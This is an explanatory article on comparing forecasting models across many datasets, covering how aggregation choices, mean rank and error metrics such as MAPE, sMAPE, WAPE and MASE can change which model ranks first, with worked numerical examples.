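# Comparing forecasting models across many datasets: percentage difference, mean rank and the averaging of error metrics

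## From a table of errors to a single verdict

Forecasting models use a quantity's past values to estimate its future ones, such as next month's sales of a product or tomorrow's electricity demand. The models range from one-line rules to large neural networks, and which is most accurate depends on the data. Researchers therefore run several models on many datasets and publish a comparison, usually with a ranking. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) explained in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* that organizations often settle on one method for a whole type of data, so they need to know how well it does across many cases.

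Comparing models across many datasets produces a table of errors with a row for each test and a column for each model. On 14 September 2026, the public leaderboard of GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark with 97 tests, had 129 entries with results on every test, according to *TW3Cast* (2026), which describes an additional entry. That makes 12,513 errors for a single error measure. Nobody can judge which model is best by reading a table that large, so every study reduces it to a few numbers per model, and the method used can determine which model ranks first.

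### Series, datasets and tasks

A series is one sequence of observations over time, such as the monthly sales of one product. A dataset is a collection of series from one source and may hold a single series or tens of thousands. The dataset from the M5 forecasting competition, which appears throughout this literature, contains 30,490 series of daily sales, one for each item in each of ten Walmart stores.

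A task is a dataset together with a forecast horizon (how far ahead the model must forecast) and an error measure. One dataset can give several tasks. For example, forecasting hourly electricity demand a day ahead is one task, and forecasting it a month ahead is another. GIFT-Eval draws 97 tasks from 55 datasets. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) drew the 100 tasks in *fev-bench* from 96 datasets. They mostly avoided reusing datasets because, they argued, tasks that differ only in horizon are correlated and add little information.

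### Testing on data the model has not seen

To score a model fairly, the analyst splits each series at a point called the forecast origin. The model may use everything up to the origin, and the analyst compares its forecasts with the held-out observations that follow. The test set length is the number of held-out observations used to score a model on one series.

The simplest design uses one fixed origin per series. It is quick and suits competitions, where the organizers must keep the test data secret. But it tests models on only one stretch of each series' history. According to a guide from the R Project, which maintains the statistical language R, an outlier or a sudden shift in level after the origin can make a poor model beat a more appropriate one. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, add that a fixed origin yields only one forecast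 per series at each distance ahead, and that the errors may reflect the season of the test period, such as the weeks before Christmas.

A rolling origin deals with this by having the analyst forecast from one origin, score the result, then move the origin forward and forecast again. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026), the test data are the last 18 months of each monthly series from the M4 competition, and each forecast covers six months, which allows 18 − 6 + 1 = 13 origins. For M5, with 28 test days and 14-day forecasts, there are 15. Tashman (2000) reviewed such tests and recommended rolling origins and multiple test periods as the more efficient and reliable way to test on individual series.

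When rolling the origin, the analyst must also decide whether to refit the model at each origin or keep the fitted model and feed it the new observations. The training data can grow as the origin advances or stay the same length by dropping the oldest values. Rolling also adds a risk of leakage, because test data at one origin become training data at the next, and a careless implementation can let the model use data from after the forecast origin. A common mistake is to normalize the whole series before splitting it.

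These decisions can change which model wins. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, compared three models of PM10, the fine airborne particles that air-quality stations record daily. They fitted each model once in one procedure and refitted it every month in the other, then scored both procedures' forecasts for the same days, one to seven days ahead. The two procedures picked different winners on most of the seven horizons at 35.3% of 425 European stations and 31.5% of 365 US stations. Shifting the refitting calendar by fifteen days, a much smaller change, altered the winner at 4.9% of the European stations. The models fitted once also had older training data, but Monahan and da Silva tested this and found that it did not explain most of the gap. Rankings changed most where the models were close in accuracy, so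 many of the swaps were probably between models that were nearly equal.

### Errors and baselines

The error of a forecast is the actual value minus the forecast value. Its absolute error is the size of that difference without the sign. The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average of these sizes over n forecasts:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

The squared error is the difference multiplied by itself, and the mean squared error is the average of those squares. Squaring makes large misses count for more. Suppose one model misses by 2 units on each of four days, while another is exact on three days and misses by 6 on the fourth. The second model has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 2, but the higher mean squared error, 9 against 4. Hewamalage and colleagues also explain that absolute errors favour a forecast of the median of the possible outcomes, while squared errors favour a forecast of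 their mean.

An error of 1.5 units means little unless we know how hard the series is to forecast. Studies therefore include a baseline, a fixed reference model. This is usually the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, or the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season (last December's sales for this December). In an example from Armstrong and Collopy, the actual value is 115, a model forecasts 120, and the naive forecast is 105. The model's error is 5, half the baseline's error of 10.

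The baseline can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, in which each value equals the one before plus unpredictable noise, the naive forecast is the best one possible, and any model that does better on the test data does so by luck. Stock prices and wind speeds are close to random walks. A study that omits the baseline on such data can rank several elaborate models without showing that none of them beats the naive forecast.

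MAE also has the same units as the data, and an average of megawatts and dollars has no meaning. Analysts therefore usually divide the errors by something in the same units before combining series. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, divides each error by the actual value. A scaled error is the error divided by a typical error of a simple forecast on the training data.

### Four rounds of averaging

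To turn individual forecast errors into a final score for a model, the analyst averages over the time points in each forecast, then over the forecast origins, then over the series in a dataset, and finally over the datasets or tasks. Shchur and colleagues take the first three steps to get one error for each model on each task. If a model crashes on a task, they fill the gap in the table with the seasonal naive forecast's error before combining tasks.

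Each of these steps sets weights, even if nobody chose them. Suppose two tasks each require forecasts for the next 30 days. One has 5 series and 20 origins, which gives 3,000 scored points. The other has 30,000 series and one origin, which gives 900,000. If the analyst averages within each task and then across the two, each task supplies half the result, and a single point in the small task carries 300 times the weight of a point in the large one. If the analyst pools all the points instead, the small task supplies only a third of one percent of the result. These numbers of origins are realistic, since *fev-bench* uses up to 20 for datasets with fewer than ten series and only one for datasets with more than 2,000.

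The data's scale can also determine the weights. In the M-competition, a contest of the early 1980s on 1,001 series, a statistician declared one method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error. Armstrong and Collopy recount a later re-examination, which found that five of the series dominated the ranking on that measure and the other 996 had little influence.

Some studies state their choice of weights. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), which presents a family of open-source forecasting tools, reports both unweighted means over series and three forecast origins on the M5 data and the competition's official weighted score. The weighted score covers 42,840 series, including totals for groups of items and stores. It is available at only one of the three origins because the official weights apply to one test period.

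The analyst can also add series together before computing any error, and this can change the ranking of methods substantially. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested forecasting methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace for technical field work. The company's existing method, which takes spending from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum, ranked second of 19 on forecasts of the market's total. It ranked seventeenth when they scored the same 19 methods customer by customer, at the same forecast origins. On the M5 data, a method of the same kind ranked first of seven on total sales and last on single items.

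The ups and downs of separate customers offset one another in the total, which makes it smooth and easy for almost any method to forecast. The total typically moves by 7% of its average level in a month, against 32% for the median customer. The extra weight that the total gives to big customers matters less. When Islam and Mohammed weighted each customer by volume in their full field of 25 methods, the company's method rose only from twenty-third place to twentieth.

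Hewamalage and colleagues note that an analyst may use a median at one step and a mean at another, and may change the order of the steps. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) computes a scaled error for each forecast window, aggregates these errors within each dataset, divides the result by the seasonal naive forecast's result on that dataset, and takes a geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n numbers) over datasets. It also reports the average rank.

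### A small table with three winners

Most of the disagreement in this subject arises in the last step, reducing a table of errors to one number per model. Even a table small enough to check by hand can produce it. The table below gives the scaled errors of three models on four datasets, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
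| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Model A is slightly better than B on three datasets and much worse on the fourth. Model C is far ahead on dataset 1, a little behind on 2 and 3, and poor on 4.

The arithmetic mean of A's errors is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 2.4) / 4 = 1.275. B's is 1.00 and C's is 1.05, so B wins. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of a model's four errors. A's product is 1.75, which gives a mean of 1.15. B's mean is again 1.00. C's product is 0.44, which gives 0.81, so C wins clearly. The mean rank is the average of a model's positions when the models are ranked from best to worst on each dataset. A comes second, first, first and third, an average of 1.75. B comes third, second, second and first, an average of 2.00. C comes first, third, third and second, an average of 2.25. A wins on mean rank, and C, which won on the geometric mean, comes last.

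| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.275 | 1.00 | 1.05 | B |
| Geometric mean | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.81 | C |
| Mean rank | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | A |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The arithmetic mean is the error to expect on a dataset picked at random from the four. The ratio of two models' geometric means is the factor by which one model's errors typically exceed the other's. The mean rank is the place a model usually takes among these particular competitors.

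The choice of error measure also changes how methods rank in published comparisons, not just in invented examples. Armstrong and Collopy ranked 11 forecasting methods on 18 annual series using six error measures. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order every time. With 90 series it rose to 0.68, so the rankings became more similar with more data but still differed.

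Three different methods lead in Islam and Mohammed's customer data, depending on the measure. DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers together, has the lowest average scaled error when the errors are squared. When they are absolute, the lowest is from TimesFM 2.5, a time-series foundation model, which is pretrained on many series and forecasts new ones without further training. IMAPA, a method for sporadic demand, has the best mean rank, but its lead is too small to mean much. The three methods' mean ranks are 10.44, 10.43 and 10.33, and Islam and Mohammed treat methods less than 0.37 apart as indistinguishable.

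In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) argue that model selection becomes difficult when there are many series instead of one. With enough test data on a single series, one picks the model with the lowest average score. Comparing models across many series requires first choosing how to combine the scores, and the mean scaled score and the mean rank sometimes select different models.

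Many studies now report several summaries together. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) lists average rank, the number of first places, a geometric mean of errors relative to a baseline, and a chess-style Elo rating. Shchur and colleagues report a win rate, the share of pairings with other models in which a model has the lower error, and a skill score, its average proportional reduction in error against the baseline. On their measure for probabilistic forecasts, Chronos-2 leads on both. Further down, FlowState has a higher win rate (73.3%) than Toto (72.4%), which is ahead of TabPFN-TS (69.7%). The order reverses on skill score, with TabPFN-TS at 41.5%, Toto at 40.8% and FlowState at 39.9%.

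## What happens when MAPE is averaged over series of different size

When an analyst averages raw errors, meaning errors in the units of the data, over series of different size, the largest series determine the result. Squaring the errors makes differences in scale matter even more. If one series has values 1,000 times as large as another's and a model misses both by 5%, the larger series adds a million times as much to the mean squared error. Because of this effect, five of the 1,001 series dominated the M-competition's ranking by root mean squared error (RMSE). According to Armstrong and Collopy, Zellner had relied on RMSE in 1986 to declare a Bayesian method the most accurate, and Chatfield exposed the problem in *Apples, oranges and mean square error* (1988). *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) also concluded that good scores on squared error in the competition were due solely to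 a small number of series, because of their scale.

Percentage errors don't depend on a series' scale, so a 5% miss counts the same in dollars or in cents. They also make rankings more repeatable. Armstrong and Collopy ranked the same forecasting methods on separate subsamples of the M-competition's series and measured how well the rankings agreed. The average correlation was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.50 for MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error. They estimated that ranking methods by MAPE on 49 series gives as much statistical certainty as ranking them by RMSE on 170.

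MAPE was the M-competition's primary measure, and businesses widely adopted percentage errors. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) collects four surveys of forecasters in organizations. The share using absolute percentage errors was 9% in 1982, 52% in 1995, and about 45% in the two surveys from 2006 and 2007.

### Small values take over

For n forecasts f of actual values y,

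MAPE = (100 / n) × (|y₁ − f₁| / |y₁| + … + |yₙ − fₙ| / |yₙ|)

Averaged MAPE is a weighted sum of absolute errors in which each error has the weight 1/|y|. Errors on the smallest actual values therefore count most, the opposite of the previous case.

| | Actual value | Error of model X | Error of model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large series | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Small series | 2 | 2 (100%) | 1 (50%) |
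| Total error | | 52 | 101 |
| MAPE | | 52.5% | 30% |

Model Y has a clearly lower MAPE, although its total error is almost twice as large. One unit of error on the small series adds as much to MAPE as 500 units on the large one, so Y's one-unit advantage on the small series outweighs its extra 50 units of error on the large one.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the series measure. If both count boxes in the same warehouse, X is the better model for most purposes, because the cost of a bad forecast depends on how many boxes are left over or missing. Armstrong and Collopy make this point about inventory, where losses depend on the dollar value of extra stock or lost sales, not on percentage errors. If one series is in tonnes and the other in dollars, the total of 52 is meaningless, while percentages at least provide a common unit.

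The same weighting occurs within a single series, so MAPE for a seasonal product depends largely on errors in the off-season. *Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting* (2026) plots the errors of a sunspot forecast before and after dividing them by the actual values, which shrinks the errors at the peaks and enlarges those in the valleys. The data in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) include bicycle hire in Seoul, where an error of about 14 bicycles is minor at busy times but a large percentage when few people are riding.

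### Zeros, negative values and extreme percentages

MAPE is undefined when any actual value is zero, because its formula divides by the actual values. This is common with intermittent demand, such as demand for spare parts, where most periods have no sales. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared TimesFM-3, Google's latest time-series foundation model, with older methods on 7,200 artificial series generated from nine processes. In the intermittent process, each period has a sale with probability 0.3, so the chance that all 12 test periods have sales is 0.3¹², or about one in two million. MAPE was undefined for all 800 series from this process, so the MAPE comparison excluded the process on which the study's other error measures disagreed most.

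Anyone who keeps MAPE has to choose how to handle zeros, and *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) warns that the choice heavily affects the result. *Hopformer* (2026), which presents a neural forecasting model, leaves out values that are exactly zero and keeps those near zero. Leaving out zeros removes any penalty for forecasting sales that never happen. If a product sells 0, 0, 0 and 5 units and a model forecasts 5 every time, its MAPE on the remaining value is 0%. Adding a small constant to the denominator makes that penalty very large instead. With a constant of 0.01, forecasting one unit when none sold counts as an error of 10,000%. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, calls for reporting which results are undefined instead of filling them in without saying so. That seems the most honest approach, though it leaves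 those series without a score.

Percentage errors are also meaningful only for quantities measured from a true zero, a point that means "none" of the quantity. Temperature in degrees Celsius has no such point. If the temperature is 10°C and the forecast is 11°C, the error is 10%. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50 and 51.8, and the error is 3.6%, so neither percentage measures the quality of the forecast.

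Series that cross zero, such as stock returns, pose a further problem because many of their values are tiny. According to *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016), when a value may be positive or negative, the forecast with the lowest MAPE is zero or close to it, because a forecast of zero always gives an error of exactly 100%. Hewamalage and colleagues nevertheless find papers in leading AI conferences and journals that use MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1, apparently in the belief that it is a generic error measure for time series.

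Percentage errors can be enormous even when all the data are positive. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, explain that when many actual values are smaller than the forecast errors, the percentage errors have a long right tail and their mean becomes highly unstable. In an extreme example, Gneiting simulates 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value that often falls close to zero. One simulated forecaster knows the process and forecasts the true mean every day, but its average absolute percentage error is still about 26 million percent.

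More data would not make that figure stable. If values near zero are likely enough, the expected value of 1/y is infinite, and so is the expected percentage error of any positive forecast. This happens even when values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 50. The MAPE from any one test is finite, but it depends mainly on the smallest actual value in that test.

The tail is much less of a problem on some data. Armstrong and Collopy expected the median of the percentage errors to give more repeatable rankings than the mean, but found the reverse, with correlations of 0.40 for the median and 0.50 for the mean. Their series were annual and quarterly economic and demographic data, which seldom come near zero.

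The remaining problem is that the percentage error has an upper limit for under-forecasts but not for over-forecasts. A sensible forecast of a positive quantity is never below zero, so an under-forecast can be wrong by at most 100%. If the actual value is 10, a forecast of 0 has an error of 100% and a forecast of 40 has an error of 300%. A model that always forecasts zero therefore has a MAPE of 100% and ranks above any model with a higher MAPE.

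For a given forecast, MAPE penalizes a miss more when the actual value is below the forecast than when it is above it by the same amount. If the forecast is 100, the error is 100% when the actual value is 50, but only 33% when it is 150. Forecasters don't know the actual value in advance, so this gives them a reason to forecast low. The asymmetry doesn't appear when different forecasts are compared against the same actual value. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 150 are both wrong by 50%.

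### The forecast that minimises MAPE

How low it pays to go can be calculated. Suppose the future value y is positive and has the probability density p(y), which describes how likely each value is. The expected absolute percentage error of a forecast x, written as a fraction, is

∫ (|y − x| / y) p(y) dy

The factor 1/y does not depend on x, so we can attach it to the density. Let C = ∫ p(y)/y dy, and define a new density q(y) = p(y) / (C y). The constant C makes the new density integrate to one. The expected error becomes

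C × ∫ |y − x| q(y) dy

Apart from the constant, this is the expected absolute error of x for a value drawn from q. Raising x slightly adds to the error for every y below x and subtracts the same amount for every y above it. The two effects balance when half the probability lies on each side, so the best x is the median of q. Gneiting gives this result as a case of a general formula and calls this median the (−1)-median of the original distribution. Because q shifts probability towards small values, its median is never above the original median.

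An example from Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE*, has values spread evenly between 10 and 50. The mean and the median are both 30. The reweighted density q is proportional to 1/y, and its median is the x that satisfies

ln(x / 10) = ln(50 / x)

This gives x² = 10 × 50 = 500, so x is about 22.4. A forecast of 22.4 has an expected MAPE of 38.2%, against 44.1% for a forecast of 30, but its expected absolute error is higher, 11.5 instead of 10. It is also about a quarter below the average value, so a shop that ordered this amount each week would order too little overall.

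The gap can be far wider when the distribution is skewed. Sales and incomes often roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which has many moderate values and a long tail of large ones. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) shows that the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE for this distribution is the mode, the most likely value. If the median is 100 and the logarithm of the values has a variance of 1, the mean is 165 and the mode is 37. A model that forecasts 37 will score better on MAPE than one that forecasts 100, and both will score better than one that forecasts the mean.

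In Gneiting's simulation, percentage error favours low forecasts to an absurd degree. A "pessimist" who forecasts 0.05 every day has an average percentage error about 18 times lower than a forecaster who knows the true mean and forecasts it. A forecast of one ten-billionth does even better, with an average error of 100%. The pessimist also wins narrowly on absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the mean is not the best forecast for that measure either. If the informed forecaster switches to the median, however, their absolute error falls to 0.86, which beats the pessimist. Under percentage error, the informed forecaster can win only by forecasting even lower than the pessimist.

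### Why more series do not help

Averaging MAPE over many series reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove the bias toward low forecasts, because that bias is present in the expected MAPE of each series. The model with the lowest average MAPE over 10,000 series will therefore tend to be one that forecasts below the median on most of them.

More data make the wrong choice more certain. For the same values between 10 and 50, a model that always forecasts 22.4 has a better MAPE than one that always forecasts 30 about seven times in ten when there are ten test values. This rises to about 97 times in 100 with 100 values, and to practically always with 1,000. A significance test would confirm the result because the difference in MAPE is real, but that difference doesn't measure how close the forecasts come to the actual values.

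This matters most when the competing models have different targets. A model trained to minimise squared errors forecasts the mean, one trained on absolute errors forecasts the median, and one trained on percentage errors forecasts something lower. MAPE can rank these three by their targets even if they have learned the same things about the data. Tofallis writes in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically selects those whose predictions are too low, and that practitioners generally do not know this.

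### Repairs and their costs

The most common way to handle the long tail of percentage errors is to use the median absolute percentage error (median APE), which is the middle value when the absolute percentage errors are sorted. A single error of 5,000% then affects the result no more than one of 60%. Armstrong and Collopy recommended median APE for choosing between methods when many series are available.

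The drawback of median APE is that it ignores how large the upper half of the errors are, so a model can improve its median APE while its worst forecasts get worse. In a study by Davydenko and Fildes, managers' adjustments to product forecasts improved median APE but worsened MAPE. The median also responds weakly to small changes in a model, and Armstrong and Collopy found it of little use for tuning their forecasting rules.

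The ordinary median is also not the best forecast under median APE. With values between 10 and 50, a forecast of 37.5 minimises the median APE, because half of the values lie between 30 and 50, and 37.5 is within 25% of all of them. A forecast of 30, the median, has a median APE of 30%. In this example, the best forecast under median APE is above the median by almost as much as the best forecast under MAPE is below it.

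Trimming is a milder version of the same idea. The analyst discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest percentage errors, often 2%, and averages the rest. Winsorizing instead replaces the extreme errors with a limit, so it retains the information that they were large. Both methods require a cut-off, and Davydenko and Fildes note that authors usually choose it by experiment and judgement.

They also point out that trimming biases the average downwards. Percentage errors are skewed, so cutting equal shares from both ends removes huge numbers at the top but only small ones at the bottom. The size of this bias depends on the cut-off and the number of observations, which makes trimmed results from different studies hard to compare. For example, if nine errors are 10% and the tenth is 500%, the MAPE is 59%, but it falls to 10% after trimming one error from each end. The trimmed figure is the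 better summary if the large error came from a typing mistake in the data, but it hides the failure if the model really was that far off.

Symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, is meant to repair the one-sided penalty. It divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

sMAPE = (100 / n) × sum of |y − f| / ((|y| + |f|) / 2)

*Lost in Serialization* (2025) reproduces an example from Makridakis, who proposed a version of symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) in 1993. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, sMAPE divides the difference by the average of the two, giving 50 / 125 = 40%. If the two values are swapped, sMAPE is still 40%, whereas MAPE is 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. The M3 competition, a successor to the M-competition, used sMAPE on its 3,003 series.

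Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, objected that this is the wrong kind of symmetry. The symmetry that matters is between errors above and below the same actual value, and sMAPE has less of it than MAPE. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 50 / 125 = 40%, and a forecast of 50 has an error of 50 / 75 = 67%. Both forecasts miss by 50, but sMAPE penalizes the under-forecast more.

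The objection is correct, but the effect on which forecast scores best can be small. With values between 10 and 50, the forecast that minimises expected sMAPE is 30.5, very close to the median. For lognormal data it is exactly the median. The claim in Davydenko and Fildes (2016), *Forecast Error Measures*, that sMAPE solves none of MAPE's problems is too harsh on this point. *Data-driven models for production forecasting and decision supporting in petroleum reservoirs* (2025), which reports sMAPE next to MAPE to offset MAPE's bias, more fairly describes sMAPE as having a small tendency in the opposite direction.

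Near zero, sMAPE is no better than MAPE. When the actual value is zero, any positive forecast has an error of 200%, whether it is 0.01 or 1,000. When the actual value and the forecast are both zero, the formula gives 0/0 and the analyst has to choose a value. On the intermittent series of Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3 has an sMAPE between 192% and 199%, while a method that repeats the last value has one of about 85%. Yet TimesFM-3 has the lowest absolute errors of the six methods when errors are scaled to each series. The sMAPE figures are consistent with counting a zero forecast of a zero value as no error. Repeating the last value often forecasts exactly zero and so benefits from this convention, while a model that forecasts a very small positive number has an error at or near 200% every time.

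Authors also define sMAPE differently. Some versions leave out the absolute values in the denominator, so the result can be negative (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*). R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* describes another version whose values are half as large, and shows that several published claims about the measure's range are wrong. A reader who compares sMAPE figures from two papers should check the formulas first.

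Another option, which Tofallis recommends, is to replace percentage errors with the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value. Forecasts of double and half the actual value then count as equally large errors. The best forecast is the median if the analyst averages the absolute values of the logarithms, and the geometric mean if the analyst averages their squares. Zeros remain a problem because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

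The table below lists the best constant forecast under each measure for values spread evenly between 10 and 50, along with that forecast's average absolute error.

| Measure to minimise | Best forecast | Its average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 30 | 10.0 |
| MAPE | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Median APE | 37.5 | 11.4 |
| sMAPE | 30.5 | 10.0 |
| Mean squared log ratio | 27.5 | 10.2 |

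Some papers instead adapt MAPE to allow zeros. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) uses a version in which a forecast f of a zero value has an error of f / (1 + f). This error is always defined, but it stays below 100% even when the forecast is 1,000 units and none are sold. The best forecast under this version is never higher than the best forecast under ordinary MAPE, and it is often zero when low values are likely.

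### When MAPE is defensible

MAPE works well when all values are positive, zero means none of the quantity, and the values are far from zero relative to how much they vary. The bias then almost disappears. If we add 1,000 to every value in the earlier example, so that they lie between 1,010 and 1,050, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 1,029.8 and the median is 1,030. Hewamalage and colleagues say percentage errors were originally used on this sort of data, namely inventory series with high volumes and no gaps, for which a percentage loss is easy to explain to a manager.

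As expected on such data, MAPE mostly agrees with other measures. Armstrong and Collopy combined the rankings from six error measures into a consensus, and MAPE's rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with it, as high as any of the six. The test is slightly circular because MAPE is part of the consensus, but a measure that was far out of line would still have had a low correlation, as RMSE did at 0.62.

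Ebrahim and colleagues report an apparent counterexample, in which MAPE and MASE favor different methods because the two sets of averages cover different series. On one of their seasonal processes, with values around 100, the seasonal naive forecast has the lowest MAPE. MASE divides the forecast error by a naive forecast's error on the training data, and by that measure an automatic version of the classical ARIMA method is best for all but the shortest series. They attribute the difference to MAPE's asymmetry, but the asymmetry has little to do with it. Their MAPE figures combine all four series lengths, including the shortest, on which ARIMA does badly. Averaging their MASE figures over the same four lengths gives the same order for all six methods as MAPE does.

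Two further conditions are that a 10% error should matter about equally on every series, large or small, and that the forecasters should know in advance that MAPE will be the measure, so that they can aim for the forecast it favours. Gneiting argues that a comparison of single-number forecasts is meaningful only if the forecasters know the measure or have been told which quantity to forecast, such as the mean or the median. A study that applies MAPE to models built for other targets does not meet this condition, while a company that sets its forecasters a MAPE target does, but should then expect low forecasts.

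### A leaderboard that counts MAPE wins

Public benchmarks still use MAPE on data that are far more varied than this. Synthefy's *MUSEval Leaderboard* compares models on 83 datasets from 19 domains, including finance, health and energy, and ranks them by the number of datasets on which they have the lowest MAPE. In December 2025 the leader was exponential smoothing, a method from the 1950s that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. It had the lowest MAPE on 20 datasets, and its average MAPE was 116.2%. By June 2026 the leaderboard had stopped working, and Synthefy's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, showed a runtime error and a last update on 28 October 2025.

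A model that forecast zero for everything would have had an average MAPE of 100%, better than the leader's. Exponential smoothing may still have beaten such a model on most of the datasets, since an error of 20% on 82 of them and about 8,000% on the last would produce the same average. Counting wins keeps such extremes from distorting the ranking, but each win still goes to the model with the lowest MAPE on that dataset, and MAPE favors low forecasts and gives more weight to errors on small values.

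## Dividing by a better scale: pooled and scaled errors

MAPE produces extreme results when an actual value is close to zero, because it divides each error by the corresponding actual value. To avoid this, analysts commonly either add up the errors and the actual values before dividing, or divide a series' errors by a measure of how much that series varied in the past.

### Pooling before dividing

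The weighted absolute percentage error, or WAPE, is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values:

WAPE = (|y₁ − f₁| + … + |yₙ − fₙ|) / (|y₁| + … + |yₙ|)

In the earlier example with actual values of 1,000 and 2, model X missed by 50 and 2, so its WAPE is 52 / 1,002, or about 5.2%. Model Y missed by 100 and 1, so its WAPE is 10.1%, although its MAPE was much lower than X's.

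WAPE is also an average of percentage errors, each weighted by its actual value. Here the large series has 99.8% of the weight. The denominator is the same for every model on a dataset, so pooled WAPE ranks models exactly as their total absolute errors do, and the largest series again dominate the ranking.

This holds only if the analyst pools all the series. *Phorecaster365* points out that computing a WAPE for each series and averaging them gives a different statistic. Each series in the example has one test value, so averaging their WAPEs gives X 52.5%, the same as its MAPE. Authors use the name WAPE for both versions. Hewamalage and colleagues define WAPE for a single series and call the pooled version normalised deviation.

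Many models also forecast quantiles, to show how uncertain the future is. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below 90% of the time. For a quantile level q, the loss of a forecast f is

The quantile loss for a forecast f of the q-quantile is 2q × (y − f) if the actual value y is above f, and 2(1 − q) × (f − y) if it is below.

Suppose the 0.9 quantile forecast is 120. An actual value of 130 gives a loss of 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18, and an actual value of 110 gives 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2. A forecast that is too low gives nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so the expected loss is lowest when one outcome in ten exceeds the forecast. At the 0.5 level, the median, the loss is the absolute error.

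Weighted quantile loss (WQL) averages these losses over several quantile levels, usually 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, sums the averages over series and time points, and divides by the sum of the actual values. If a model gives the same number for all nine quantiles, its WQL equals its WAPE. Benchmarks often label WQL as CRPS, after the continuous ranked probability score. That score covers every quantile level, and WQL approximates it.

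### Scaling by the series' own past

The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides a model's mean absolute error on a series by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data. Suppose a product's quarterly sales over two years were 10, 20, 30, 20, 12, 22, 32 and 22. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from four quarters earlier, so it missed by 2 in every quarter of the second year, which makes the scale 2.

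In the third year the product sells 14, 24, 34 and 24, and a model forecasts 12, 26, 30 and 20. Its absolute errors are 2, 2, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3, so its MASE is 3 / 2 = 1.5. In general, for T training values and a seasonal period m,

a = (sum of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| from t = m + 1 to T) / (T − m)

MASE = MAE / a

For a dataset, the analyst computes this for each series and averages the results.

Scaled quantile loss (SQL) has the same denominator but replaces the absolute error with the quantile loss. If the model's 0.9 quantile forecasts for the four quarters are 16, 28, 36 and 26, they exceed the actual values by 2, 4, 2 and 2. The losses are 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.5, and dividing by the scale of 2 gives 0.25. SQL is the average of nine such numbers, one for each quantile level.

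Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in 2006, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. They tried four simple methods on three real series: one from the M3 competition, the monthly stock returns of Walt Disney, and the monthly sales of a lubricant. The older measures were often infinite or undefined, and MASE was the only measure they compared that was usable on all three series.

Their argument concerned percentage errors and also the relative errors that Armstrong and Collopy had recommended. Relative errors divide each error by the naive forecast's error at the same time point. When a series repeats a value, the naive forecast's error is zero, and so is the denominator. This happened with the M3 series, and Hyndman and Koehler note that repeated values are very common in real data. Relative errors also have infinite variance, so their average can be unstable even when no denominator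 is zero.

One could instead divide a model's MAE by the naive forecast's MAE over the same test period, but this needs several forecasts per series. MASE takes its scale from the training data, so it works even with a single forecast. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) adds that MASE meets the conditions of the standard test for equal forecast accuracy, while various other measures do not.

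MASE also accounts for some series being harder to forecast than others. Tichy, writing in *Foresight* about demand forecasts for the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, warns that an error of 70% of mean sales may be extraordinarily good for slow-selling products and catastrophic for fast-selling ones. If daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent purchases, even the best possible forecast has an expected error of 74% of mean sales for a product that averages one sale a day, but only 8% for one that averages 100. The best forecast's MASE is about 0.7 for both, because their day-to-day changes in sales differ by nearly the same factor as the errors do.

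Unlike percentage errors, MASE is also the same for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, because it uses only differences.

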